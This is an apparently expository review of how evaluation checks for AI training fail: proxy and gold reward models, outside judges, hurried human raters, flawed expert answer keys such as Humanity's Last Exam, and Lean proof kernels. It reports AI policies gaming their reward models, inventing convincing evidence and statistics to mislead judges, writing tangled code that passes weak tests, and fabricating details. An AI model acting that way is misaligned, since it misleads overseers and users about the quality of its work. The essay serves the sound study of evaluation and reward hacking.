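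Random noise in the proxy can't explain the falling part of the curve. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero with equal variance. Answers with a proxy score of 2 then have an average gold score of 1, and those with a proxy score of 4 have an average gold score of 2. Harder selection therefore raises the average gold score half as much as the proxy score, but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the proxy's errors on answers unlike those it learned from. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

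### What the substitute buys and what it leaves out

A gold model is cheap to run and scores a given answer the same way every time. The experiment treats its score as correct by definition, so every disagreement counts as the proxy's error. Human raters are inconsistent, which would have made the curves noisier, and paying them for thousands of measurements would have been too expensive.

The design assumes that the gold model's scores match people's judgments, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation. In one of their examples, the gold model scored a wrong answer above a right one. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", it gave "A sponge" 0.48 and an incorrect answer about a pothole 0.55. The pothole answer was the one the proxy ranked highest among 30,000. Such errors matter most if the policy can learn to cause them.

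The proxies were also more like the gold model than like people. All of them were GPT-3 models, and the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels, which lacked the inconsistency of human labels. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not transfer. If people differ from a proxy more than a large GPT-3 model does, real quality would probably peak earlier than the gold curve suggests. The experiment is good evidence that quality peaks and then falls, but weaker evidence about when a developer should stop optimizing.

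### From Reddit votes to a trained storyteller

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used the same design for creative writing. Several links connected human readers with the finished policy:

1. Reddit users voted on short stories. A dataset called LitBench pairs stories written for the same prompt and counts the one with more votes as better.
2. Raychev and colleagues trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 of these pairs. On 1,000 other pairs it agreed with the votes 79% of the time.
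3. The gold judge relabelled about 21,800 further pairs, and smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from its labels.
4. The smaller judges compared new stories written by policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and training made each policy more likely to write stories like the winners.

A smaller judge can agree closely with the gold judge, and the gold judge with the votes, without the smaller judge agreeing closely with the votes. One of the smaller judges matched the gold judge on 83% of the validation pairs, so its agreement with the votes could be anywhere from about 62% to 96%, depending on whether its disagreements with the gold judge added errors or corrected them. These figures also all come from stories written by people. Raychev and colleagues had no measure of how well the gold judge matched human readers on stories by trained policies, which it rated in the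 main experiment.

That experiment compared smaller "thinking" judges, which wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, with smaller "answer-only" judges, which gave only the verdict. The thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. But when Raychev and colleagues used the judges for training, the answer-only judges produced the better policy in 7 of 8 matched comparisons, according to the gold judge. Even among judges of the same kind, the more accurate one wasn't always better for training. A thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3%.

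In one of the thinking runs, the gold score rose and then fell, much as in 2022. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. These are Elo ratings, which come from chess, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The two judges use separate scales, so only the directions are comparable.

Raychev and colleagues then had a different, larger model compare the policies' stories on 40 prompts in each of two settings. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases. The 95% interval runs from 42% to 63%, so the test doesn't show which kind of judge is better, but it is evidence against a lead as large as the gold judge found. The gold ratings in those two settings were 135 and 269 points apart, which would imply about 60 wins in 80. Part of the difference may come from the instructions,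 which told the second judge to consider originality and coherence and not to favour length. Raychev and colleagues had also chosen each run's best moment by its gold rating, so the gold judge's errors had some influence on the comparison.

In one of the two settings, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories shared the same opening line. A judge that is given two stories for one prompt cannot detect this, however accurate it is, but anyone who read ten of the stories in a row would notice.

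The gold judge was an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family as all the smaller judges. Raychev and colleagues suggest that on unfamiliar stories the trained judges may fall back on the preferences of the models they started from. The gold judge and the answer-only judges might then share those preferences, and the 7-of-8 result would partly measure how closely the judges resemble each other. Nobody has tested this. Raychev and colleagues propose comparing the gold judge's verdicts with those of its untrained parent, on both human-written and policy-written stories.

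### Gains that the gold model doesn't back

A gold model's errors can't be detected from its own scores alone, so Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, averaged the scores of two gold models and compared the result with outside judges. Both gold models had 8 billion parameters and came from the same series of reward models, but one was built on a Qwen model and the other on a Llama model. They agreed with each other on 91.4% of 444 test pairs. Two of Google's Gemma models agreed with the combined gold score on 85.4% and 86.4% of the pairs. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed on 87.0% of the pairs it decided, but it often changed its verdict when the answers were swapped, and counting those cases as half agreement lowers its figure to about 79%. The gold models may agree slightly more with each other because of their shared training, but less consistent outside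 judges would produce the same pattern.

Wang and colleagues put proxy and gold scores on a common scale and calculated how much of the proxy's gain the gold score failed to match:

$$1 - \frac{\text{rise in gold score}}{\text{rise in proxy score}}.$$

If the proxy score rises by 2 and the gold score by 1.2, the unbacked share is 40%. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the unbacked share was 41% and 43% for the two combinations with a Qwen policy, and 61% and 66% for the two with a Llama policy. The gold score levelled off and barely fell. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a penalty that kept the policies close to their starting point. Gao and colleagues left that penalty out of most of their runs.

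The policies learned different habits from different proxies. Wang and colleagues asked about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist. The Qwen-based proxy scored confident invented details above honest uncertainty, and policies trained on it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. The Llama-based proxy rewarded displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Policies trained on it invented details in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. The gold models scored fabrication well below honest uncertainty in the original models' answers, so they could detect the fault that the Qwen-based proxy rewarded.

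In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues used the gold models during training. Each answer had some chance of being checked. A checked answer received the gold score instead of the proxy score, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. They varied the chance of a check and the size of the penalty but kept their product at 1, so the expected penalty stayed the same. Outside judges then compared the trained policy's answers with those from before training.

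| Answers checked | Fine | Unbacked share of proxy gain | Gold score | Outside judges prefer trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41% | 1.67 | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 20% | 1.72 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 21% | 1.71 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 11% | 1.90 | 71.4% |
| All | none | none | 2.24 | 75.7% |

Frequent checks with small fines worked better than rare checks with large ones. With the expected fine held constant, each tenfold increase in the frequency of checks raised the outside judges' preference by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Part of the difference is probably because rare fines had to be huge to keep the expected fine the same, so a few fined answers dominated whole training updates. More frequent checks also put more gold scores into training. But at a check rate of 5%, checks without fines raised the preference to only 68.0%, so most of the benefit seems to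 have come from the fines.

The unbacked share can be a misleading measure of success. In the 2% row it halved, mostly because the proxy score rose less, while the answers hardly improved by either the gold score or the outside judges. In the 5% row the gold score also stayed almost flat, but the outside judges' preference rose by about 4 points. Wang and colleagues had chosen the outside judges as their main measure for these runs because a gold score used in training is no longer a neutral evaluator.

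### When both judges read the same rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked a policy as it learned to answer medical questions. GPT-4o mini, the proxy judge, graded its answers against rubrics during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded answers to a separate set of questions as the gold judge. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score on the same answers rose to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

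To counter this, they left out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no criterion earned a reward every time. For the largest model, dropping about half the criteria raised the gold score late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science.

Yang and colleagues defend their gold judge by pointing out that if it were too strict or too lenient by a constant amount, its whole curve would shift up or down, but would not bend downwards while the proxy's rose. They concede that a gold judge whose errors change along with the policy could produce the same pattern, so they also looked at the answers. Late in training, these were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which supports their view that the decline was real.

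But the two judges still graded against the same criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated a judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric. Their reference was a panel of three leading models from different companies, which agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria newly accepted by the training judge were rejected by all three panel models. That share grew from 39% to 65% when GPT-4o mini was the medical training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger judge.

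Mahmoud and colleagues also had strong judges compare answers without the rubric, and these judges preferred the model from before training, on 78.4% of prompts according to Gupta and Joshi. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate, relevant and concise. The earlier evidence that the stronger judge had fixed most of the problem did not reflect these losses, because a gold judge that uses the proxy's rubric will miss whatever the rubric leaves out, however capable it is.

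### Is it enough to be better and unseen?

Experimenters can reply that a gold model only has to be more accurate than the proxy and stay out of training, so that nothing pushes the policy towards the gold model's particular mistakes. Gehrmann (2025) takes a related view in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*. He argues that researchers should build reward models and evaluation metrics with the same methods but, because of Goodhart's law, should not use one in place of the other.

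Exploits that a policy learns against a proxy can also work on a gold model that the policy never trained against. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the proxy judges had learned from a gold judge's written reasoning. Policies trained against these proxies scored well with the gold judge, partly because they had found patterns that fool strong judges. One policy, which started from the small model Llama 3.1 8B, found patterns that also fooled GPT-4.1. This is probably near the worst case, since it's hard to think of a closer tie between proxy and gold than copied reasoning.

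Reward models that share a pretraining run, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, can also share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared reward models from the same run with reward models from different runs. It found that when one reward model scored an answer highest, others from the same run overrated that answer too. Averaging several reward models therefore reduces reward hacking but doesn't end it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if the proxies are unbiased and their errors are independent, the policy's shortfall in gold score shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of proxies $n$ grows, but averaging can't remove an error that all the proxies share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise reports that related judges on a panel add less information than their number of votes suggests.

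Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors independent either. Gehrmann had language models judge whether summaries were faithful to news articles. Two of the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, but the judges matched the human labels only about 70% to 74% of the time. Two judges with that accuracy and independent errors would agree on about 60% of items. Some of the shared "errors" may be faults in the labels, because the human raters agreed with one another on only 73% of items. Even so, the two models' verdicts were clearly far from independent.

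Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence against the ancestry objection. Their proxies overrated answers from policies of their own family by about 0.1 standard deviations, but this bonus was fixed and gave the policy no extra room to exploit the proxy. At equal optimisation pressure, the difference in unbacked share between related and unrelated policies and proxies was close to zero, with an uncertainty of about 10 percentage points either way. The amount of training data mattered far more. In best-of-64 sampling, the unbacked share averaged 17% for proxies trained on 80,000 pairs and 42% for those trained on 5,000.

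This result weakens the objection but doesn't answer it. Wang and colleagues varied how closely the policy was related to the proxy, but a gold model is compromised by being closely related to the proxy. They also trained all their proxies on the same gold labels, so the experiment couldn't show the effect of sharing labels. Mahmoud and colleagues have more direct evidence on shared errors. Their weak judge wrongly accepted about seven times as many answers as their strong one, but the mistakes fell into the same categories in nearly the same proportions. For example, both judges often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Better judges may therefore make the same kinds of mistakes less often. However, a single model described all the mistakes before they were sorted, which could have made them look more alike.

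Adding known exploits to a reward model's training data doesn't stop a policy from hacking it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) retrained a reward model on pairs in which the worse answer showed a known exploit. The policy hacked the new model too, mostly in different ways. The policy's score on a separate evaluation rose and then fell while the reward kept rising.

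How much shared errors matter depends on what the gold model is used for. An exploit that works on both the proxy and gold models raises both scores, so shared errors tend to hide overoptimisation. If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, as Yang and colleagues found, something has probably gone wrong, unless the gold model is just giving lower scores to an unfamiliar style. A gold score that keeps rising is weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

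Yang and colleagues used the same proxy and gold judge with and without dropout, so the gold judge's errors probably affected both methods equally, which makes their comparison fairly sound on this point. Raychev and colleagues compared two kinds of proxy, one of which resembled the gold judge more than the other did. Errors it shared with the gold judge could have determined which kind scored better.

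Outside judges are a cheap way to look for such problems. Wang and colleagues spent 29 cents on 2,100 queries to Claude. But neither they nor Raychev and colleagues asked human readers which of the trained policies' answers were better, a check the 2022 design also lacked. Training can mislead human readers too, however.

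## Human judges and expert answer keys

Experimenters often treat human verdicts as final, even though some mistakes persuade people more than others. Training can make this problem worse, because a reward model that learns from people's approval also learns what persuades them.

### Three minutes per answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on two kinds of task. The reading comprehension task used QuALITY, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The programming task used APPS, a set of contest-style problems with an average of 34 tests each. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

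For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. People typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 for passing a problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with a person's verdict almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

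They then recruited new judges. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage available. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the work came from before or after training.

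| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong work judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the models' work was correct, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

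When defending a wrong answer, the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which the code tended to pass. One of its programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

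Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness. The models' work became more accurate, and judges accepted wrong work far less often than after the ordinary training. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

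The study didn't vary the judges' skill or the time limit, so it can't show whether giving judges an hour per program would have closed the gap. The percentages shouldn't be applied to current models, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes on tasks like these but may produce more convincing arguments for the mistakes it still makes.

### Which check overrules which

Wen and colleagues treated an answer key and a set of tests as the truth and found that human judges fell short, whereas METR let maintainers overrule tests. Both choices are reasonable because the two groups were asking different questions. Wen and colleagues asked whether a program gives the right output, and 34 tests can probably determine that better than a student with ten minutes. METR asked whether a project would accept the code, which is up to the project's maintainers.

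Suppose one program is right on every input but unreadable, and another is clear but fails on a rare input. A thorough set of tests accepts the first and rejects the second, while a hurried reader may do the opposite. Neither check ranks above the other until someone specifies what they want to know. Both can still rank below a third check, since an expert with unlimited time and all the test results could reasonably overrule either one.

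A person who judges a program's correctness poorly can still judge well whether to merge it. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which hid their bugs from people judging correctness. A maintainer deciding whether to merge these programs might well have rejected them for their tangled logic, and that would have been the right decision.

The reading task complicates the order further because three to five people, working without a time limit, had set QuALITY's answer key. The answers treated as correct in that half of the study were therefore also human judgments, and the study compared people in a hurry with people who had time.

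### An exam that models had to fail

If hurried judges are unreliable, experts can write an answer key in advance. The best-known attempt is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025. It has 2,500 public questions by nearly 1,000 contributors, on subjects from mathematics to classical ballet. The answers are short, so a language model can compare them with the key at little cost. The accuracy of the check then depends mainly on whether the key is correct.

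Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) first had to try each question on several leading models. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, in case that was a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 qualifying questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors refine the questions, and organisers and expert reviewers made the final selection. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports that 6,000 candidates went from refinement to the final selection.

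Reviewers didn't have to fully check a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Many of the questions need graduate-level knowledge and a long derivation, so a reviewer could approve a question without knowing whether its answer was right.

This process favours wrong answers. If the key is wrong, a model that works out the right answer "fails" the question, and the question goes through. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and that all of those got through. Their share of the surviving questions would be

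$$\frac{0.05 \times 70{,}000}{13{,}000} \approx 27\%.$$

The 5% is invented, and the calculation is rough, because some of the attempts may have been repeated tries at one question and a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the contributor. But the filter removed more than four fifths of all attempts and would have removed hardly any with wrong keys, so it must have raised the share of wrong keys among those left several times over. OpenAI's audit of the coding problems that o3 kept failing had the same bias.

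The organisers also offered $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, and co-authorship to everyone whose question they accepted. This attracted experts, but it gave contributors a reason to defend questions that the models had answered incorrectly.

### How many answers are wrong?

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, ran its agents on the exam's chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and noticed errors in the answer key. It reported that 29 ± 3.7% of the key's answers to these questions conflicted with published evidence.

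Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of them. Each question had several reviewers, and its author could reply to objections. When they counted every question to which even one reviewer objected, the figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore seems to come from how the two groups counted disagreements, though they may also have examined somewhat different questions.

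Good arguments support the stricter rule. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, which needn't be perfectly correct. Other questions rest on a contributor's own laboratory experience, which a literature search can't confirm. But a contributor who replies to objections benefits if the question is kept, and hardly anyone else can check an answer that rests on unpublished experience.

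The answer key also has errors in physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions, chosen because they needed several steps of reasoning. The reviewers found that the official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible.

Errors in the answer key also make high scores harder to interpret. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores about 85%. A model that scores 95% must match many of the wrong answers, either because it has seen the key or because it makes the same mistakes as the contributors.

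### Repairing the key

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit so far and covers all 2,500 questions. In the first of its two stages, outside experts judged each question's wording, answer and explanation separately. Several leading models also tried each question eight times, to show where their answers differed from the key. Other experts then weighed this evidence and kept a question only if both its wording and its answer seemed sound. Of the 2,500 questions, 641 passed unchanged.

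In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to the flawed questions, models suggested more, and a final group of experts chose or combined the proposals. They repaired 1,170 questions. They left another 689 as uncertain, either because the experts disagreed or because the question depended on unstated assumptions or specialist knowledge the experts lacked.

Fewer than three quarters of the exam's questions were wrong, because only 624 of the 1,170 repaired questions needed a change to the wording or the answer. The other 546 had faults only in the explanation, which doesn't affect scores.

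| Estimate by | Questions | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | Answer conflicts with published evidence | 29 ± 3.7% |
| Phan and colleagues | Sample of 200 from the whole exam | Experts disagree with the key, after the author's reply | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | The same | About 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagrees | 25% |
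| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | Answer incorrect or physically impossible | 16% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Wording or answer needed repair | 25%, with another 28% uncertain |

Some repairs depend on what one takes the question to mean. One computer science question concerned speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes the next token and a target model accepts it with probability

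$$\min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right).$$

The question was how often the target model accepts the draft model's proposals if the two models are identical. The original answer was "less than 1", because different routines on the same chip give slightly different numbers. The auditors changed it to exactly 1, because the two probabilities are equal in theory. Their reading is more natural, but an engineer who had measured the rate on real hardware could fairly object.

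Zhai and colleagues then tested seven models on the old and new versions, leaving out questions with images. Scores were about 8 to 11 percentage points higher on the new version as a whole, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 33.4% to 43.3% overall and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the changed questions. The faulty key had distorted the seven models' scores but not their order, whereas stronger tests on SWE-bench Verified did change the agents' order.

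After the repairs, all seven models did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole. Perhaps the changed questions were never especially hard and got into the exam only because their keys were wrong. But the new key may also have moved towards what models tend to say, since the auditors had seen the models' answers and models had suggested some of the repairs. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Specialists could test for this by solving a sample of the changed questions without seeing any model's answer.

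### Experts compared with experts

Much professional work has no answer key, but researchers can at least measure how often expert judges agree. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI in *GDPval*, using 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as legal work, nursing and industrial engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, each of which would take an expert about seven hours. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's, without labels, and spent over an hour on each comparison. They could still sometimes tell who had written what, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

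A grader's score $H$ was 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders was the average of

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|,$$

so a grader who preferred the model and one who called a tie agreed by half. Experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time on this measure. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time.

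Two graders who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time. Agreement between experts was 20.8 points above that level, and the automated grader's agreement with experts was 15.7 points above it. The five-point gap therefore means that the automated grader had about three quarters of the experts' margin over chance. It also agreed less with experts when it graded strong OpenAI models, which are the ones OpenAI most needs to evaluate. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this lower agreement with earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. OpenAI still recommends human graders.

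The experts' 70.8% agreement also depends on which models they are grading. If a weak model loses 90% of its comparisons, two graders who each picked winners at random with those odds would agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). At even odds, they would agree only half the time. Agreement therefore tends to fall as models approach human quality, even if the graders are as careful as before. Patwardhan and colleagues did find the highest agreement on the weakest models.

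Agreement between judges also doesn't guarantee accuracy, although statisticians can estimate accuracy from agreement under assumptions about how judges' errors are related. Two lawyers may disagree about a memo because one missed a mistake, or because they prefer different styles and neither is wrong. Discussion can help separate these cases. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), experts rated critiques of arguments independently and then discussed their disagreements, narrowing the vast majority of the large ones. Many of the original differences were therefore probably oversights, though people also give way to confident colleagues. Before most of that discussion, the two main raters' scores were closer to each other than GPT-5's were to theirs, with an average error of 0.139 against 0.208 on 209 critiques.

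### Authors as judges of research

Research is harder to judge than most office work, because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. The usual check is peer review, which is unreliable at large AI conferences. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

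Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used judges who knew the subject far better. For each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main research question, six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments. One question was about how to control the personas of language models, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The submissions' authors then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for the conference.

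The authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and they were confident in both verdicts. The agent had done all the engineering without help, but it had dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and drawn conclusions that the evidence didn't support. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal existed.

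An author who has spent months on the same question can recognise a shallow answer that a conference reviewer with a few hours might miss. But these authors knew that an AI had written the papers, may have favoured their own approach, and were co-authors of the study that reported the grades. Unlike METR, which had maintainers review human patches alongside the AI ones, Kirgis and colleagues had no human work for comparison, so nobody knows what grade these authors would have given another research team's paper on the same question.

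The low grades are still believable. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which is enough for rejection without review. The agent's own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance either and raised many of the same objections as the authors, though it was more lenient and mostly returned "Weak Reject". One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight. Because both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, so the experiment can't show whether any of these AI reviewers would recognise a good paper.

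The agents also did not mislead their judges in the way that Wen and colleagues' models had. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more attractive. The agents usually gave up their more attractive claims when experiments failed. However, nobody had trained these agents on the authors' approval, and the earlier models became more misleading when they were trained on their judges' approval.

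The main drawback of this method is the time it takes. Experts needed days to review each paper, so the study covered only two. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a later benchmark of open research problems, uses original authors only to confirm that a proposed problem has no known published solution. A GPT-6 Astra judge grades the agents' work four times, and a part of the work passes only if at least three of the four verdicts are favourable. Repeated grading can't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time. Asking the original authors to grade even a small sample would show how often that happens.

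## Machine-checked proofs: the strongest candidate for a final check

In mathematics, a computer can settle whether a proof is valid without relying on anyone's judgement. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that software does the checking. Much of the recent work uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. In November 2026 Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that people rushed to run it through a proof checker he had just created.

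### What a kernel certifies

Every expression in Lean has a type. The type of 3, for example, is "natural number". A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. If `h` is a proof that P implies Q, and `p` is a proof of P, then `h p`, which applies `h` to `p`, is a proof of Q. A long proof combines many such steps. Lean's kernel, a small program, works out the type of the finished expression rule by rule and accepts the theorem only if that type matches the statement.

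The rest of Lean includes tools that search for proof steps and a front end that turns what people type into full expressions. None of these parts has to be correct, because the kernel should reject any bad proof that they, or an AI using them, build. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but nobody has to read them all to trust the result. People can instead examine the kernel, which is far smaller and the same for every theorem. They can also write their own kernel to check the proof, because Lean can export it in full.

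Machine-checked proofs have advantages that no other check offers. A theorem about all whole numbers covers every one of them, whereas a test suite tries only a limited number of inputs. A persuasive style, which fooled the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment, has no effect on a kernel. Optimisation pressure does no harm either, as long as the kernel has no bugs, because a check that never accepts an invalid proof gives a system no exploit to learn. When Gao and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of 30,000 answers to a riddle, the top-scoring answer was wrong. A company could generate 30,000 attempts at a proof, keep the only one that passes, and trust it as much as if it had been the first attempt.

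A rejection is much weaker evidence, since the proof may lack only one small step. The kernel also cannot check proofs written in ordinary prose, as most mathematical proofs have been.

The kernel's acceptance is also narrow. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) defines it as certifying only that a given proof establishes a given formal statement. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one, and that the software reporting a success actually ran the proof through the kernel.

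### When the statement is wrong

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ if $n$ is a whole number of at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematician's blog about Lean, gives a two-line version that omits the word "positive". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so this version is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it.

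An error that makes a theorem false will therefore come to light when every attempt at a proof fails. An error that leaves a true statement that is easier to prove is worse. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately introduced one into Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered version requires only that the sum of the two primes minus the even number be zero, and in Lean's natural numbers, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives zero. The primes 3 and 3 then meet the requirement for 20, because $6 - 20 = 0$. All six kernels on a public checking site correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement is true, and another kernel would have accepted it too.

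Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such errors in five benchmarks for AI theorem provers. They ran automatic checkers on 13 released versions of the benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total, and got 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, the checkers also produced a machine-checkable certificate, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

The 4,833 findings in 10,318 problems don't show that nearly half the problems are faulty. Several versions are copies of the same benchmark, so one fault can be counted many times, and one problem can set off several checkers. Most findings are also only warnings. A checker flags a division, for instance, if it can't prove that the divisor is nonzero, though the surrounding code may guarantee that it is. On the ProverBench benchmark, a language model that read the context dismissed 35% of the findings.

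Of the 398 certified defects, 199 are places where ProverBench declares something as an axiom, which Lean treats as true without proof. A prover could then "solve" the problem by citing the axiom, but the statement itself may still be correct. The automatic checkers also miss any omission that leaves a statement true, so there could be more than 398 real defects.

Omitting one hypothesis can make a formal statement false. A problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad is to prove that the segments joining every two of 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. An early Lean version in the benchmark CombiBench represented the points as a function that gives each of 997 labels a location, but it lacked the hypothesis that different labels have different locations. All 997 labels could then share one location, leaving a single midpoint, so the statement was false.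 The repaired version adds the missing hypothesis in one line.

The first version also mistakenly paired each point with itself, which made every original point a red midpoint. If the points are evenly spaced on a line, they have exactly 1,991 midpoints, and the self-pairs add the two end points, for a total of 1,993. If someone had added only the missing hypothesis, the statement would have been true but slightly weaker than the olympiad problem, because someone could prove it without counting two of the red points. A search for counterexamples would have revealed the missing hypothesis but not the self-pairs. The repaired version excludes self-pairs.

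Contradictory hypotheses are another danger, because any conclusion follows from them. Another CombiBench problem concerned a repeating sequence of letters whose shortest period is $N$. The Lean version required that no number below $N$, including 0, be a period. But shifting a sequence by 0 places never changes it, so 0 always counts as a period. No sequence could meet the requirement, so a prover could finish this olympiad problem almost immediately by pointing out the contradiction.

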